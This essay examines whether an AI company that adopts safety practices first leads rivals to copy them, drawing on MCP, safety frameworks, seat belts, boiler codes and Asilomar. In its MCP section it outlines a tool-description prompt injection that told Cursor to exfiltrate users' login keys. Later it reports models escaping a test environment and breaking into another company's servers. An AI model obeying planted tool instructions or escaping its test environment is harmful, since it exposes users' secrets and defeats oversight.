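The choice of light-water reactors had mixed consequences for safety. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. A light-water reactor packs a lot of power into a small core, which is ideal in a submarine, but the core can overheat quickly if cooling fails. Utilities then ordered reactors many times larger than the Navy's. By the late 1960s American regulators could no longer assume that the building around a large reactor would contain a meltdown, so they began to rely much more on emergency cooling systems. Cooling failures led to the partial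 meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and to three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011.

It's far from clear that the world would have been safer if another design had become standard instead of the light-water reactor. Some gas-cooled designs heat up more slowly when cooling fails, but a gas-cooled reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 wasn't a light-water design either.

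Having one dominant design also helped, because a lesson from one accident applied to many similar plants. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to share such lessons. But US regulators wrote their general design criteria for water-cooled reactors, which made it harder for a company with a different design to get approval.

The Navy chose light-water reactors for reasons that had little to do with the safety of power stations near cities. Engineers and regulators later had to make large plants safe using a design chosen for a different purpose. An AI company that goes first could put its successors in the same position, particularly if others extend a system it designed for one use to riskier uses.

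### How groups abandon a convention

A law can change even the side of the road people drive on, because it moves everyone at once and nobody has to switch first alone. In 1955 about 83% of Swedish voters opposed switching from the left to the right. The government decided to switch anyway, and the whole country changed sides early on the morning of September 3, 1967.

A committed minority can sometimes replace an established convention without a law. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put people into ten online groups of about 20 and paid them to agree on a name for a face in a photograph. The members met in pairs, and each saw only what their partner had chosen. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one, and they varied the size of this minority from group to group.

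Minorities smaller than 25% of the group failed to change its convention. When the minority reached about 25%, most of the others quickly switched. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Damon Centola said that a minority of 24% has very little effect, so activists can give up without knowing how close they were.

Centola and colleagues expected the 25% threshold to vary with the setting. Their experiment made change easy, since nobody had a reason to prefer one name over another and people could switch without penalty. A company that makes money from an existing practice will hold out for longer. There are also so few frontier developers that 25% could mean one or two companies. That might encourage a careless company that hopes to change the industry's habits as much as a careful one, because the experiment's result didn't depend on the new convention being better.

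AI models form conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar naming game with groups of language-model agents. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but the whole group came to use the same name without central direction. Committed minorities could also overturn the group's choice, but the size they needed varied widely with the model and the name.

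In the experiment, unlike in Arthur's model, some names won more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference between them. So if agents from many companies begin to settle on shared ways of working, their conventions may depend on small tendencies in the models as well as on whose agents arrived first.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the clearest case so far of an AI company setting a technical standard. It gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a company's files. The owner of a tool writes a small program, called a server, that describes what the tool can do. An AI application that supports the protocol can read this description, and the model can then generate a request to use the tool.

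The benefit grows with adoption, much as in Arthur's model. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate pieces of software without a shared protocol, but takes 110 with one. Each new application makes servers more worthwhile to write, and each new server gives application developers another reason to support the protocol.

In March 2023, OpenAI launched plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside tools, but it withdrew them about a year later. Anthropic's MCP, which came after plugins, was open for anyone to use, and rivals adopted it quickly. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, Google DeepMind in April, and Microsoft by the end of May.

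The first version gave servers no standard way to check who was connecting or what they were allowed to see. This mattered less while most servers ran on the user's own computer, but it became a serious gap once companies wanted to offer servers over the internet. A revision in March 2025 added a login system based on OAuth, a widely used method for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. A revision in June required applications to specify which server each access token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't trick them into handing over a token for a different one. Supporting the login system remained optional.

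Logins also don't stop an attacker from hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads. A server can pass every identity check and still supply such a description. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description told the AI coding assistant Cursor to read the user's private login keys and send them along with the sum.

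The protocol relies mainly on advice for security. Its specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a model's request to use a tool, but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its security principles. Each company therefore decides how often to ask users for permission, and asking less often makes an agent more convenient.

This limits what MCP can show about setting safety norms by going first. Rivals had to copy the message format for their products to work with existing servers, but they could leave out the human approval and still be compatible. Anthropic could have made the login rules compulsory from the start, which would have given rivals less choice, but a more demanding standard might not have spread as fast.

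Even a careful company may choose badly when it goes first. Anthropic released MCP without a basic security feature, then helped add it within months, while the protocol was still new enough to change. Its willingness to correct the mistake is to its credit. Later changes are likely to be harder. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, when it transferred ownership of the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic set up the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, as part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software.

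### Weak network effects and fast copying

In most of the AI industry, early choices may not get locked in the way they do with keyboards and protocols. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a product gains little value from other people using it. They were writing about competition between the United States and China, but their argument also applies to companies. They say users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch based on cost and convenience. If they're right, an early lead won't lock users in, and a careful company's design choices may disappear if it loses market share.

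They also argue that leads are short because competitors copy the leader. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked at scale, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

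Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the lead depends on enormous investment and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. They also concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies will find lasting advantages. For example, an assistant that has learned a user's habits over several years might be hard to leave, even if nobody else uses it.

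The objection is convincing for chatbots but much less so for the connections between AI systems. MCP has strong network effects, and it helps explain why models are interchangeable, since customers can change models without rebuilding every connection to their tools. Fast copying also spreads safety practices poorly. A competitor that wants to match a model's abilities has a commercial reason to work out how the model reasons, but often has no such reason to reproduce the tests and safeguards around it.

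If the early choices that last are technical standards, a company may not need the most capable model to set them. Anthropic had far fewer chatbot users than OpenAI when it released MCP, but OpenAI still adopted the protocol. A company does need enough standing for others to take its proposal seriously, and building Claude gave Anthropic that standing. But the protocol spread because it was open and useful, and a developer somewhat behind the leader could have offered the same thing.

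## How rivals come to copy a leader's safety practices

OpenAI had a selfish reason to adopt Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Rivals have no such reason to adopt most safety practices, so if one spreads anyway, they must be responding to some other pressure.

### Why a rival might copy

Amodei says customers and the media sometimes push companies to copy a leader, as do recruits who tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. He thinks people underestimate these forces because their influence is decentralized, like Adam Smith's invisible hand. A leader can also make copying easier by publishing its methods, and can show by staying in business that a precaution is affordable.

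Customers mostly push for protection from harms that fall on themselves. A company whose AI agent deletes its files will complain quickly, and the developer has a strong incentive to fix the fault before a competitor does. But that company has little reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon.

Media comparisons can cover a wider range of practices, because journalists and campaigners choose what to grade. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave nine developers letter grades for safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh, so publicity evidently doesn't move every company in the same direction. A ranking also mainly rewards a company for being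 ahead of the others, even if its own grade is mediocre.

Published methods can spread widely when they are useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train AI systems using human judgments about which of two behaviors was better. They saw it partly as a safety technique for goals that are hard to write down. By 2023, nearly every major chatbot used a version of it. But the technique also made chatbots much more helpful, so its spread is poor evidence that rivals will copy safety methods that only add to their costs.

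Of the ways a leader can get rivals to copy its safety practices, showing that they are affordable depends least on the rivals' goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that one developer's commitment is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical. Regulators and a rival's own employees can cite that evidence even if the rival would prefer to ignore it. It is less persuasive when the rival is a small company, which may not be able to afford what a rich one can.

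None of these pressures works well on a practice that outsiders can't see.

### Experiments on leading by example

Economists have studied leading by example with games in which helping the group is costly. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets only 0.4. A purely selfish player therefore contributes nothing.

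Suppose that one player goes first, in view of the others. If the leader gives one extra token and each of the three followers responds by giving r extra tokens, the leader's earnings change by

−1 + 0.4(1 + 3r) = 1.2r − 0.6

The leader loses money unless each follower matches at least half of the extra contribution (r ≥ 0.5). Each follower gains 0.4 + 0.2r, so followers benefit even if they don't respond at all. At r = 0.25, the leader loses 0.3 tokens and each follower gains 0.45.

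Real followers do respond to a leader's example, but often weakly. In 2003, Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden reported an experiment in which players chose how much to put into an investment that paid them but harmed everyone, as pollution does. Groups played both with a leader who set a good example and without one, and followers invested about 13% less when they had a leader.

In 2007, Werner Güth and colleagues ran the shared-fund version with groups of four. Contributions rose when one member contributed first. They rose much more when that leader could also exclude someone from the group, a power closer to regulation than to setting an example. When groups could choose whether to have a leader, most failed to install one, even though groups with leaders earned more.

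Leaders in this kind of experiment usually contribute more than their followers. Since everyone receives the same payment from the fund, the leaders end up with less money than their followers. Depending on r, they may also end up with less than they would have in a group without a leader.

In 2018, Simon Gächter and Elke Renner published an experiment that helps explain why followers respond to a leader. They asked followers how much they expected others to contribute. At first, the leader's contribution strongly affected both these expectations and what followers gave. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had given before than to what the leader was giving now. After a bad start, a leader could hardly repair the damage by giving more.

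This partly supports going first, because an example has the most influence before people have seen how others behave. It also means a few conspicuous laggards can undo that influence.

AI companies have some reasons to follow a cautious leader, and some reasons to refuse, that players in these games don't have. A careful company can, for example, attract better recruits or win customers' trust. But AI companies also compete for customers, so one that refuses to follow may take business from the leader while still benefiting from the leader's caution.

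### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo's three-point seat belt is probably the best-known case of a company giving a safety invention to its rivals. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a belt that crossed the chest and hips and fastened with one hand. Volvo began fitting it to the front seats of its cars in Sweden in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent.

Volvo also provided evidence that the belt worked. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 crashes involving Volvos in Sweden. People without belts died across the whole range of speeds, but nobody wearing one died in a crash below 60 miles per hour.

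Volvo's rivals were slow to adopt its combined lap and shoulder belt, even though they had a free design, a working example and, after eight years, excellent data. In the United States, carmakers made simple lap belts standard in front seats around 1964, after several states had begun to require belts or anchor points for them. Federal rules required shoulder belts in the front from 1968, but manufacturers often met them with a separate strap that was awkward to use. Most American cars did not have a combined belt until the 1974 model year, when federal rules called for one.

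Fitting cars with seat belts didn't get most people to wear them. A 1983 survey of American cities found that only about 14% of drivers did. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them, other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear a belt. Use rose more abruptly in Britain, from about 40% of people in front seats before wearing belts became compulsory in January 1983 to more than 90% soon afterwards.

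Twenty-four years after Volvo introduced its seat belt and let other carmakers use the design for free, most American drivers still didn't wear seat belts. Volvo's example still mattered, because lawmakers could require a device that already existed and that Volvo had tested on real roads. Volvo may also have recovered the cost, since it built a lasting reputation for safety.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an AI company follows a safety practice it has announced, whereas a carmaker can see whether a rival's car has seat belts.

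### The spread of safety frameworks

Advocates of the race to the top most often cite frontier safety frameworks as their example. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The other eight were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

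The spread of frameworks among leading developers then seems to have stalled. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. The five with established frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) were all on METR's list already. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Twelve frameworks appeared in just over two years, a much faster spread than that of the three-point seat belt, but it is unclear how much of this was imitation of Anthropic. METR, whose staff had already tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, introduced the idea in 2023. OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework in October 2023, days before the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety.

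Governments applied more direct pressure at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also did so that month. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments.

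Eight of the 20 signatories fell short despite having a deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six that had produced no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

The dates suggest that Anthropic's example alone led at most two rivals to publish safety frameworks within eight months, and that the summits prompted most of the others. But governments needed a specific practice to request, and by the time they met in Seoul, two large developers had already shown that a company could publish a framework and keep releasing models. Anthropic may have influenced more companies by making that request easy to write than by making rivals want to follow its example.

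### What the companies copied

The frameworks also differ a great deal in substance. METR recorded which elements each of the twelve contains:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some arrangement for accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
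| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised to revise its policy from time to time, which is easy to do. Four made no promise about when they would stop developing a model, and that promise could be the most burdensome one on the list.

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same companies' frameworks more strictly. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

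A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies' frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median framework scored a third of that, and about half as much as Anthropic's. If imitation were working well, the frameworks ought to have moved closer to 54%, because each company could read the others'.

The largest gap was in governance, where a score of 75% was possible and the median was 20%. This is surprising because naming a responsible executive requires no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described a position like a chief risk officer in detail, and three other companies mentioned something related. METR had found some arrangement for accountability in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the companies zero for internal audit. Companies seem to have copied the topics that safety frameworks cover more readily than the specific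 practices.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had thought of yet, so a follower had no good example to copy in these areas. Several companies also judged their risks relative to competitors'. They would then be following each other, like the followers in Gächter and Renner's game, and their standards could fall together.

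Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so the scores may not reflect whether a company follows its policy or how carefully it behaves. Their criteria also reward detail, which may favor Anthropic because its policy is long. And a framework from a young industry will look less developed than aviation's, which draws on a century of practice.

### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to testing behavior. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering such things as outside testing, watermarks and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each of the 16 signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its promises.

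The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13%. The average for the commitment to protect model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

That shows a weakness in leading by example, though it doesn't prove that eleven companies had poor security. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses, and some of the signatories mostly don't develop their own models. But if a company keeps its security practices secret, its rivals can't copy them, and recruits and journalists can't embarrass the rivals for not copying them.

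The six highest-scoring companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety practices. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Members may have learned from each other or felt watched. It is at least as likely that being large and having frontier models gave these companies more safety work to disclose and led governments to approach them first. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help separate these explanations.

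### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a limited group first and widens access as it learns what can go wrong. OpenAI made an early attempt to make this practice normal with GPT-2 in 2019, but a problem emerged within months. That August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the same size. They said the computing had cost about $50,000.

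OpenAI's later approach, keeping the model on its own computers and selling access, spread much further. Google and Anthropic do the same with their best models. But this arrangement also protects a valuable asset from competitors, so both companies might well have chosen it without OpenAI's example.

Rivals that released their models to everyone at once made restraint harder to sustain. In April 2022 OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to a small group and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. That August, Stability AI released a competing model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later. It said it had improved its safeguards, and it may have been ready to open access anyway, but by then the waiting list was keeping few people away from the technology. In January 2025 DeepSeek also made its R1 reasoning model freely downloadable,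 and a developer cannot take back that kind of release.

The strongest case of a rival following a leader's safety practices came in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of trusted organizations and waited until June to release Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public.

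On September 30, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes this as mirroring Anthropic's approach. Google had a strong commercial reason to release the model widely, since it arrived after a long gap at the top of the company's range (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

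This looks more like the race to the top than anything that happened with GPT-2. Anthropic had shown that a developer could keep its best model from the public for months without falling behind its rivals. But Google faced the same danger as Anthropic. Early testers used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal data, and a company with such a model has reason to worry about hackers whatever its rivals do.

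The US government had also shown that launching quickly was risky. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds days after its release, and the government later restricted OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. By September the US had a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release, and Google gave the government early access to Argon. A cautious company could have learned as much from Anthropic's trouble with the government as from its restraint.

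### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company can examine how it trains its models and whether it follows its own rules, not just test the finished product. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and rivals' leaders quickly endorsed the idea. By September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) could cite supportive statements from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

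The letter, which more than 100 people signed, listed conditions that would make the practice credible. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and control over what they write. Companies should be able to remove only narrow categories of sensitive information from the findings, and only for a limited time. Evaluators should also have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

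Not all of Anthropic's own arrangements pass this test. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design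 of the models. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public.

Other evaluators work under tighter terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. So the leader was also under pressure, some of it from the evaluators.

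OpenAI announced a narrower version in November. According to Mowshowitz, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehavior in a single large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. A fourth firm, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say when OpenAI has refused.

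OpenAI says evaluators will get "deep access", including source code, training data and discussions with researchers. Some of this is more access than any outsider had before, which is a real gain. But rivals were much quicker to make the same promise as Anthropic than to follow its practice.

It's also hard to say how much of the gain is due to Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both companies' plans followed incidents in which AI systems acted improperly. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Then, on September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists an independent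 external auditor or evaluator as one of the accord's four layers of control.

OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its agreements, but the accord doesn't require employee-level access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over safety that same week. Under this pressure, OpenAI needed to address outside scrutiny. Anthropic's pledge probably influenced what OpenAI promised, and the accord then gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

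Even if rivals copied a leader's safety practice perfectly, that would not show whether the practice works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Pressure does not reach everyone

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepts that competition can improve safety. If users complain that a model is untrustworthy and one company finds a fix, its rivals will hurry to find one too. But he objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls this the adoption problem, and he cites Meta's 17-month delay as evidence that the race to the top isn't very fast. He also wants lawmakers to "lift the floor" so that the least careful developers have to meet some minimum.

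Making each developer likely to adopt a vital precaution may not be enough to get all of them to adopt it. If nine frontier developers each have a 90% chance of adopting it and decide independently, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Developers influence each other, so the real figure could be higher, but pressure from recruits or the press has to work on every one of them. The Future of Life Institute gave its lowest grades to companies in the United States, China and France, which have different customers, recruits and newspapers.

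The force of this objection depends on the type of harm. If chatbots give bad medical advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use them, so persuading the three or four most popular developers to adopt safeguards would prevent most of it. A leader's example can do a lot of good in that case. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a single developer without safeguards might be enough to make that possible, because the person looking for help would go to that developer.

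Anthropic hasn't claimed that the race to the top is sufficient, as Adler acknowledges, and Amodei now also calls for legislation. The companies that most need to change are often the last to follow a leader's example. Z.ai, for instance, promised a safety framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 but hadn't published one two years later.

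## How company practice becomes law

A company that leads on safety can influence what the law requires, and the law can bind companies that ignore the leader's example. Legislators rarely have the time or expertise to design safety rules for a new technology. They can much more easily find something that leading companies already do and require it of everyone. They know that the practice is feasible, and the companies that already follow it have little reason to object.

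Copying leading companies' practices into law sets a minimum standard for the rest of the industry. It can also limit what the law requires, because lawmakers tend not to go beyond the practices they borrow. If the best developer tests its models for four dangers and there is a fifth, the law probably won't require testing for it either.

According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so Amodei thought detailed rules could easily create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that started from company practice by requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, hoping the disclosures would later help legislators write more precise rules.

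American rules for steam boilers and for genetic engineering also began outside government.

### Steam boilers

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. By then, Congress had effectively regulated only steamboat boilers. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, recounts the history of that regulation in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Between 1816 and 1848, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people. A law that made negligent owners compensate victims' families didn't reduce the number of explosions, but a stricter law in 1852 did.

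On land, insurers acted before most lawmakers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold policies that included regular inspections. Around 1916, Fitch explained in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspections used up about half of a boiler insurer's premiums, and that cutting inspections risked increasing losses by much more than it saved. Inspectors also saw enough boilers to learn what went wrong with them. Between 1906 and 1915 they found nearly 1.7 million defects, more than a tenth of them dangerous.

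The insurer Hartford wrote its own construction standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But an insurer has no power over an owner who doesn't buy insurance, or over a manufacturer who ignores the association.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the state responded by setting up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. Other states wrote different rules, and manufacturers had to meet the rules of every state they sold in. One campaigner for uniform laws recalled seeing a boiler with 22 official stamps on it.

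Manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single code. According to ASME, its president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed one in 1911. The committee that wrote the code included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors, and its chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. The committee published 114 pages of rules in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* records that some manufacturers opposed the limits on pressure and that several railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules. One Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

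In California, the engineers' boiler code became law through the orders of a state commission. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* explains that the legislature gave the commission broad power to issue safety orders, which were easier to change than statutes. The commission took advice from unpaid committees of boiler manufacturers, insurers, unions and large users such as Standard Oil. Its orders took effect in January 1917 and reprinted the code in full.

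Deaths eventually fell. Boiler explosions killed 383 Americans in 1905, by Leveson's figures. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002) puts the toll from boilers and pressure vessels at 127 over about a decade, or just under 13 a year. The code does not account for the whole decline, because over the same century manufacturers learned to weld boilers and control them automatically, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines.

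Britain provides better evidence that standards work. It began enforcing high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people there. The United States, with about twice the population and much the same technology available, had 27 times as many deaths.

The American system had large gaps. California's first orders exempted railroads and farms and set special rules for older boilers, which couldn't meet the new code. Washington had no statewide boiler law until 1951, according to the state Department of Labor & Industries' *Celebrate the 75th Anniversary of Boiler Law in Washington*. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB chairman wants more states to adopt ASME pressure vessel code* reports that 11 states still didn't require companies to follow the code for pressure vessels, decades after the society published it.

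*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers and standards bodies develop rules for AI agents in a similar way, though it says they would have to update the rules much faster. The comparison is weakest for catastrophes. Boiler insurers had thousands of explosions to learn from, and it was clear whose boiler had exploded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that insurers always struggle with rare disasters, harms spread over many people, and harms that nobody can trace to a cause.

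### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who began combining DNA from different species in the early 1970s had no record of accidents to learn from. They worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance and escape.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments, joined other leading researchers in an open letter. They asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists protested.

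About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976.

The guidelines matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and an exit shower. A second scale covered the bacteria. At its middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Anthropic later borrowed this general approach from biology for its AI Safety Levels, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous.

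Several bills to regulate the research failed in Congress, so the NIH enforced its guidelines mainly by threatening to withdraw funding, which gave it little power over private companies. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, was debating a total ban on the research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). In 1977 the city instead made the guidelines binding on everyone within its limits, with some additions.

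As experiments continued without causing harm, the NIH relaxed the rules. The first revisions were slow, and some of the largest came only in the early 1980s. Still, one of the system's strengths was that the rules could be loosened, because the scientists at Asilomar had very little data when they set them.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work, at some cost to themselves. He also acknowledges that self-interest played a part, because they wanted the research to continue and didn't want to leave the rules to others. The conference left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, which Berg defends by saying that both were still distant. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups were also absent.

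Berg doubted that the same approach would work where people had large economic interests. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before the Asilomar conference, but the biotechnology industry barely existed yet. AI companies have far more money at stake.

Asilomar supports only part of the case for going first. The scientists had influence because they led their field, but they used it during a pause in research, before anyone had a product to sell.

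### From company frameworks to AI law

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the principles behind its Responsible Scaling Policy and similar frameworks had helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union. The table lists what each agreement or law took from company practice and what governments added.

| Measure | Already company practice | Added by governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
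| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Published frameworks with thresholds for dangerous abilities | A shared deadline for publishing them |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Frameworks; safety reports on new models | A list of dangers that every signatory must assess; deadlines for reporting serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published frameworks; safety reports on new models | Fines; incident reports to the state; protection for whistleblowers |
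| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Much the same as in California | A state oversight office; incident reports within 72 hours |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams; outside evaluators | Shared deadlines; minimum standards for internal controls |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code is also an example of governments improving on the company practices they borrowed, because it requires signatories to consider whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, a danger that most companies' frameworks had left out.

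California made the companies' own promises enforceable. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law specifies which topics a framework must cover, but each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

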